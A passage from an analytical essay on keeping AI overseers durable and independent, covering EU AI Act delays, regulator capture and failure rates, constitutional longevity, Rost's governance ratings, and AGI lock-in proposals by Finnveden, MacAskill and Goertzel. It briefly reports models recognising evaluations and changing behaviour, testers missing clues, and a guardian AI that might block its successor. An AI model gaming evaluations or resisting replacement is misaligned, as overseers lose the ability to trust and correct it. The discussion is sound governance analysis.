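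The delay also lets more systems escape the duties indefinitely. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A recruitment program that a company launches in early 2027 could therefore remain exempt for as long as its design stays much the same. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties without enlarging this exemption by requiring systems launched after 2 August 2026 to comply once the duties began.

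The Commission had proposed something closer to an if-then rule. If it found that standards or other guidance were ready, the duties would have started six months later for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which gave companies more certainty but removed the chance of an earlier start. Lawmakers could still change the fixed dates, and companies that didn't prepare for August 2026 have already saved money by waiting.

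Any asymmetric rule also has to define loosening, since few lawmakers describe their own proposals as loosening. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, although the preamble to the amendments refers to making compliance easier without reducing protection. A workable definition would cover any change that removes a duty, makes it less demanding or lets someone comply later.

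### Mistaken restrictions

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act is too strict on high-risk systems, and that lawmakers postponed the problem without fixing it. If she is right, making the rules harder to loosen would preserve the mistake. It might also make regulators reluctant to tighten them, since errors would be hard to undo.

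One remedy is to make fast restrictions temporary. A regulator could impose one within 30 days, but it would expire after a year unless the regulator confirmed it through the full procedure, with evidence and an outside review. An expiry date brings back the risk that a restriction lapses by accident, so the restriction should stay in force while a review is under way, and the review should have a firm deadline.

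Regulators can also grant narrow exemptions and leave the general rule in place. The Montreal Protocol lets governments jointly approve essential uses of a banned chemical. They used this power to allow CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the 1996 deadline, while manufacturers developed alternatives.

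## Keeping an overseer alive and independent for decades

A regulator can confirm a temporary restriction or grant an exemption only if it still exists, has expert staff and can rule against the companies it supervises. AI overseers have had little time to show that they can last. In November 2023, Britain and the United States created the first government institutes for testing frontier models, and they had renamed both by June 2025.

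### How overseers fail

A new government can abolish an overseer or cancel the powers it relies on. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He didn't need a vote in Congress because Biden had created the requirements by executive order. Rost notes that California's SB 53 has since filled part of the gap.

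A government may also keep an overseer but change its job. British ministers created the AI Safety Institute without legislation, and in February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute. Rost counts two changes to its mandate in 15 months and notes that it no longer covers bias, discrimination or broader harms to society. That June the American government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes have continued to test models for dangerous hacking ability. But a minister who can change an institute's mandate without a vote could do so after an unwelcome finding.

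Cutting an overseer's budget attracts less attention than abolishing it. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year leaves little room for cuts. Older regulators are vulnerable too. According to Rost, the FDA has lost about 15% of its workforce while the number of AI devices it supervises keeps growing.

An overseer that can't pay well loses staff to the companies it supervises. If a quarter of the staff leave every year, only 24% of new recruits remain after five years. People who hope for a job in the industry also have a reason to go easy on it. This is one way capture happens, where an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. In 2010 an official report found that an inspector at the Minerals Management Service, which policed American offshore drilling, had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there. The agency also sold drilling leases and collected royalties,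 so strict safety enforcement could reduce the revenue it was supposed to raise.

An overseer can also survive an election but pass to people who want to misuse it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what happens when governments use AI to make administrative decisions. To make those decisions reviewable, an agency sets stable criteria for which actions pass and which need closer review. The criteria help outsiders spot abuse, but a later government inherits them and can keep revising a proposal until it passes. Peterson imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. In a traditional agency, the leader would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to the press. An AI system could process all the cases and write a plausible justification for each.

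In Peterson's model, once penalties deter open violations, combining more auditing with more standardisation can raise the risk of this hidden kind. The model doesn't show that any government has done it, and Peterson doesn't want agencies to stop keeping records. A more modest lesson is that agencies should limit how often insiders can test variations of a proposal on the review system.

International bodies can lose their members or their legal basis. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any state leave on 90 days' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had already used. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the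 pandemic and never resumed, so the treaty was in force for almost six years without them.

### The arithmetic of survival

If an overseer has the same chance *h* each year of failing from any of these causes, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
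| 1% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An overseer with a 2% yearly risk of failure has about an 8% risk per American presidential term, which many officials would consider safe, but only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, it needs a yearly risk of about 0.1%.

Having several overseers helps. If three independent bodies each have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, there is a 74% chance that at least one does. That chance falls to 57% if half of each body's 2% annual risk comes from something that would end all three at once, such as a hostile government that controls all their budgets.

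Replacing failed bodies can help even more than starting with several. If someone always replaces a failed body within a year, separate failures would remove all three only if they happened in the same year. If each body has a 2% yearly risk of failing, the chance of losing all three this way within 50 years is about 0.04%. A shared cause with a yearly risk of 1% would still have about a 39% chance of removing all three at once in that time. It therefore makes sense to put overseers under different governments, laws and funders before adding more under the same ministry.

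### How long constitutions and international bodies last

Constitutions are a useful comparison because they are usually meant to outlast any one government. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) finds that half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. (The publisher's description says nine years, but nineteen matches the book's estimate of life expectancy.) If the risk of a constitution ending were the same every year, a nineteen-year median would mean a risk of about 3.6% a year and a 16% chance of lasting 50 years.

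The three researchers collected data on when constitutions began and ended and what they contained. They then estimated the hazard, the chance that a constitution ends at a given age if it has lasted that long. This method can include constitutions still in force, whose final age nobody knows. In an earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), they found that wars and other crises made constitutions more likely to fail. Their theory treats ambitious leaders as a principal threat. In the book, they also conclude that some design features can substantially reduce the danger.

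One such feature is the ability to change. According to The Local, only 14 of the 900 or so national constitutions ever enacted have reached 100 years, though many were enacted less than a century ago. Norway's dates from 1814, and Ginsburg and Melton credit its long life to how easily Norwegians can amend it. The procedure still prevents hasty changes, since parliament can vote on a proposed amendment only after the next general election.

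Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer existed. Her count published in 2020 was 218 of 561, or 39%. The 561 include recent organisations that have had little time to fail, so the percentage isn't a yearly risk. Her later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of their failure.

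She also found that organisations with many varied members lasted longer. That might be because they could survive any one member leaving, but successful organisations also attract members. Large bodies seem much safer. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds only 21 cases of a major organisation ending since 1815.

But an organisation can exist without doing its job. In 2018 Julia Gray studied international economic organisations and judged that only about half were functioning. The others were dead or were what she called zombies, which kept operating without making much progress. New START was arguably a zombie for its last six years. The survival figures for international organisations therefore probably overstate how long an AI overseer would remain useful.

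*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* covers 1815 to 2014 and finds that losing one member may make no difference to an organisation, while losing several raises the risk of collapse. The departure of a region's dominant power can even prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation. An AI inspection agency might likewise survive an American or Chinese departure, but it would lose access to many of the developers it most needed to inspect.

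### Designs for endurance

**Protected funding.** A levy on developers, or a budget that a legislature sets for ten years at a time, would make it harder for a government to withhold money from an overseer. Neither would protect the overseer from its own leaders. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank instead of a yearly vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 a new acting director declined to draw the next instalment and told staff to stop most of their work. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

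**Fixed terms.** The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, with one term ending every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president can fill two seats in four years and four, a majority, in eight. With nine members serving 18-year terms, a president could still fill four seats in eight years, but four would not be a majority. Long terms have a drawback in a field that changes this quickly. A member who began a 14-year term in 2012 would have taken office five years before researchers published the transformer design. Fixed terms also depend on someone enforcing them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, although the law allowed removal only on a few grounds and he did not claim that any of them applied.

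After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the American government split the Minerals Management Service so that the people who enforced safety no longer worked for the agency that raised revenue. An AI law could similarly separate the body that tests models from the one that promotes the industry, and give control of appointments and funding to different branches of government. Anyone who wanted to disable the oversight would then have to control several institutions. Emergencies would be harder to handle, though, unless one body had clear authority to stop a model immediately.

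**Overlapping overseers.** If one of the EU's national authorities fails, the AI Office or another country's authority may be able to make up for it. Rost gives the EU's arrangement a fairly good mark for resilience for this reason, but notes that most of the bodies were not yet operating in early 2026. Overlap is useful only if each overseer does its own checking, because three regulators who rely on the same company report could all miss the same danger. Public tools offer a smaller safeguard. Britain's institute has published Inspect, its software for evaluating models, so others could keep using it if the institute closed, although they would have no authority to act on the results.

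The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared successful institutions, which were between 100 and more than 1,000 years old, with others that had failed. Farmers in Valencia, Spain, for example, wrote down irrigation rules in 1435.

She identified eight features that the lasting institutions shared. They had clear boundaries, so people knew who could use the resource. Their rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who had to follow the rules could help change them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had an easy way to settle disputes, governments respected their right to organise, and larger systems were made up of smaller ones.

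Small, rising penalties would suit AI regulation well because a regulator might hesitate to use a halt order for a first offence. Ostrom's principle about monitors needs more care. Villagers who overuse their water also suffer when it runs out, so they have good reason to choose strict monitors. AI developers would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. If they chose the monitors, the result would be much like today's self-regulation, so the public needs a say in who the monitors are. AI is also harder to monitor than water, because a model's abilities can change without anyone noticing, while farmers can see when the water is low.

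### What redesign may not fix

In a study published in April 2026, Rost examined six AI governance arrangements to see which of their weaknesses better institutions could repair. Rost rated each arrangement on legitimacy (whether the people it binds could reasonably accept the reasons for its decisions), accountability (whether an independent body can see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences) and corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or stop the AI system). Rost also rated each on non-domination (whether affected people can challenge decisions), subsidiarity (whether the lowest suitable level of government decides) and resilience (whether the arrangement keeps working under stress).

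| Test | Sentencing software in American courts | FDA rules for AI devices | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections, as a model for AI | Britain's AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
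| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Apart from the nuclear comparison, the arrangements run from the smallest capability gap on the left to the largest on the right. Rost suggests that corrigibility and resilience depend mainly on design. A regulator can order a company to switch off a system without understanding how the system works. Britain's institute fails on corrigibility because it has no power to give such an order. The gap seems to harm legitimacy and non-domination more directly, because people can't assess or challenge reasoning they can't follow.

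Rost thinks most of the failures are accidents of circumstance or can be fixed by redesign, but finds early signs of two that may be neither accidental nor fixable. Models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour, so giving an institute more power to test them would not make its results reliable. AI abilities also have no physical equivalent of the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors count.

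The evidence for this division is thin. One person gave all the ratings, and the systems with the largest capability gap also have some of the weakest institutions. Without the voluntary commitments, the systems have three, one, three and four strained or failing marks, in order from the smallest gap to the largest, which is not a clear trend. Corrigibility may also depend on capability more than Rost suggests, since an order to switch off a model works only if the developer can still switch it off. A more practical warning is that even the FDA, which has the best ratings overall, has one strained mark, for resilience, largely because of staff cuts.

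### Institutions run by AI

AI could one day remove many of the reasons that institutions fail. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it.

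Their argument has four steps.

1. **Store the goals.** A written constitution leaves later readers to argue about what its authors meant. An AGI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders could preserve much more detail. Computers could keep exact copies in many places, so that no local disaster destroyed them all.
2. **Build AI systems that pursue the goals.** These systems would run the administration, the economy and the armed forces, so the institution would not depend on officials or soldiers who might change sides.
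3. **Prevent drift.** An AI that learns about a changing world may also change its values. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put major decisions to a vote among several copies.
4. **Prevent disruption.** If the institution began with overwhelming military and economic power, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop rivals from arming. Natural disasters would pose little threat, since it would have copies everywhere and would not depend on crops.

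The first step, protecting stored data by keeping several copies, is the easiest to accept. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of damage, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Computers already use similar methods.

The fourth step is expensive but not absurd. The paper compares the computing power of a human brain to eight A100 chips, which cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year. If prices fell at the historical rates the paper gives, the yearly cost would drop to between $300 and $15,000 over a decade. The larger assumption is that one institution would gain uncontested dominance.

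Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of the second and third steps, and the third looks weakest. Voting corrects random errors, but copies of the same AI share its blind spots, so one new argument might persuade them all. Resetting an AI does not completely solve this, because a copy from 2050 would have to learn a great deal about the world before it could judge a dispute in 2200, and what it learned might change its values.

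The paper suggests that several copies could hear the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. If they still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject in future. At the extreme, it could stop research in philosophy and even technology. That might keep the institution's goals fixed, but only by preventing people from finding out that they were wrong.

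The loyalty tests also assume that the testers are at least as capable as the AI, so that they would notice any clue that could reveal the test to it. Current evaluators often miss such clues. Finnveden and colleagues can reply that a dominant institution would have much more time, could refuse to build systems more capable than its testers, and could choose designs that are easy to inspect. Their argument is therefore more convincing for a distant and very cautious institution than for a government that rushes to hand enforcement to the first capable AI and so might preserve something other than what it intended.

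Another uncertainty is how much difference ending human ageing and death would make. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the paper also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls lock-in a weak point of his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

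### How a short hold on power could become permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill applies the argument to constitutions and treaties in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce its constitution, give it authority over military and police AI, and restart the original version to check whether later versions had changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution. Two rival states could also agree that all their military and police AI would obey a treaty, provided each could verify how the other had built its systems. Such a treaty would be far harder to abandon than New START was.

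A regime would not need all this technology at the start. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Any constant risk eventually ends an institution. At 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. But if a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and the risk keeps halving as the periods double, its chance of never losing power is about 81%.

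MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough in this century to deserve attention now. Most past rulers who tried to entrench themselves eventually failed. He argues that they failed because they died, depended on other people and faced foreign rivals, and that AI could weaken all these limits.

### Goertzel's temporary guardian

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary AI overseer. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would stop dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely, and it would have to hand over control within 200 years. The AI would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or taking actions that a large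 majority of people would oppose.

Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that governments are too slow to stop them all. He also thinks a guardian of limited intelligence would be easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably stayed friendly. But according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

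The handover is a serious weakness in Goertzel's design. The guardian must give control to a more intelligent AI, not to people, but it would also have orders to block any technology that threatened its goals. It might reasonably classify its successor as such a threat, and nobody else would have the power to enforce the deadline. Goertzel instructs the guardian to stay open to the possibility that it has misunderstood its goals, but admits that it could misunderstand that instruction too. He claims that the plan is better than the alternatives, but not that it is safe. The abstract of his later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also mentions a version that would block vastly superhuman AI forever.

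### An overseer that fails or one that cannot be removed

An overseer that collapses leaves people unprotected, while one that nobody can remove may enforce a mistake forever. Which is worse depends partly on how long the danger lasts. Suppose an ordinary overseer has a 2% chance of failing each year, a government takes three years to replace it, and each year without an overseer brings a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Over 50 years, the total risk of catastrophe during these gaps would be about 3%. A permanent AI overseer that worked perfectly would avoid that risk, but if its founders had more than a 3% chance of giving it disastrously wrong goals, people would be safer with the ordinary one.

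If people learned nothing over 1,000 years, the gaps would add up to a risk of about 43%, and the permanent overseer could look much better. If they halved both the time needed to replace a failed overseer and the danger in each unprotected year, the risk would fall to about 14%. People can make such improvements to an institution only while they still control it. Founders would also find it very hard to show that goals meant to last for centuries had less than a 3% chance of containing a disastrous error, given how often past societies have been confident about moral views that later generations rejected.

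Some permanence may still be worth having. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders approve, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, or prevent any group from locking in its own values, while leaving other questions open. Even a narrow ban would need to be correctable, because an AI enforcing it would have to decide what counted as a forbidden weapon.

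States that wanted AI to enforce a treaty could give it authority for five years at a time and require a vote to renew that authority. Several governments could each have the means to switch the AI off, and could practise doing so while people still knew how to run the inspections themselves. If the states failed to agree on a renewal, enforcement would lapse, as New START did, but they could still negotiate another treaty.
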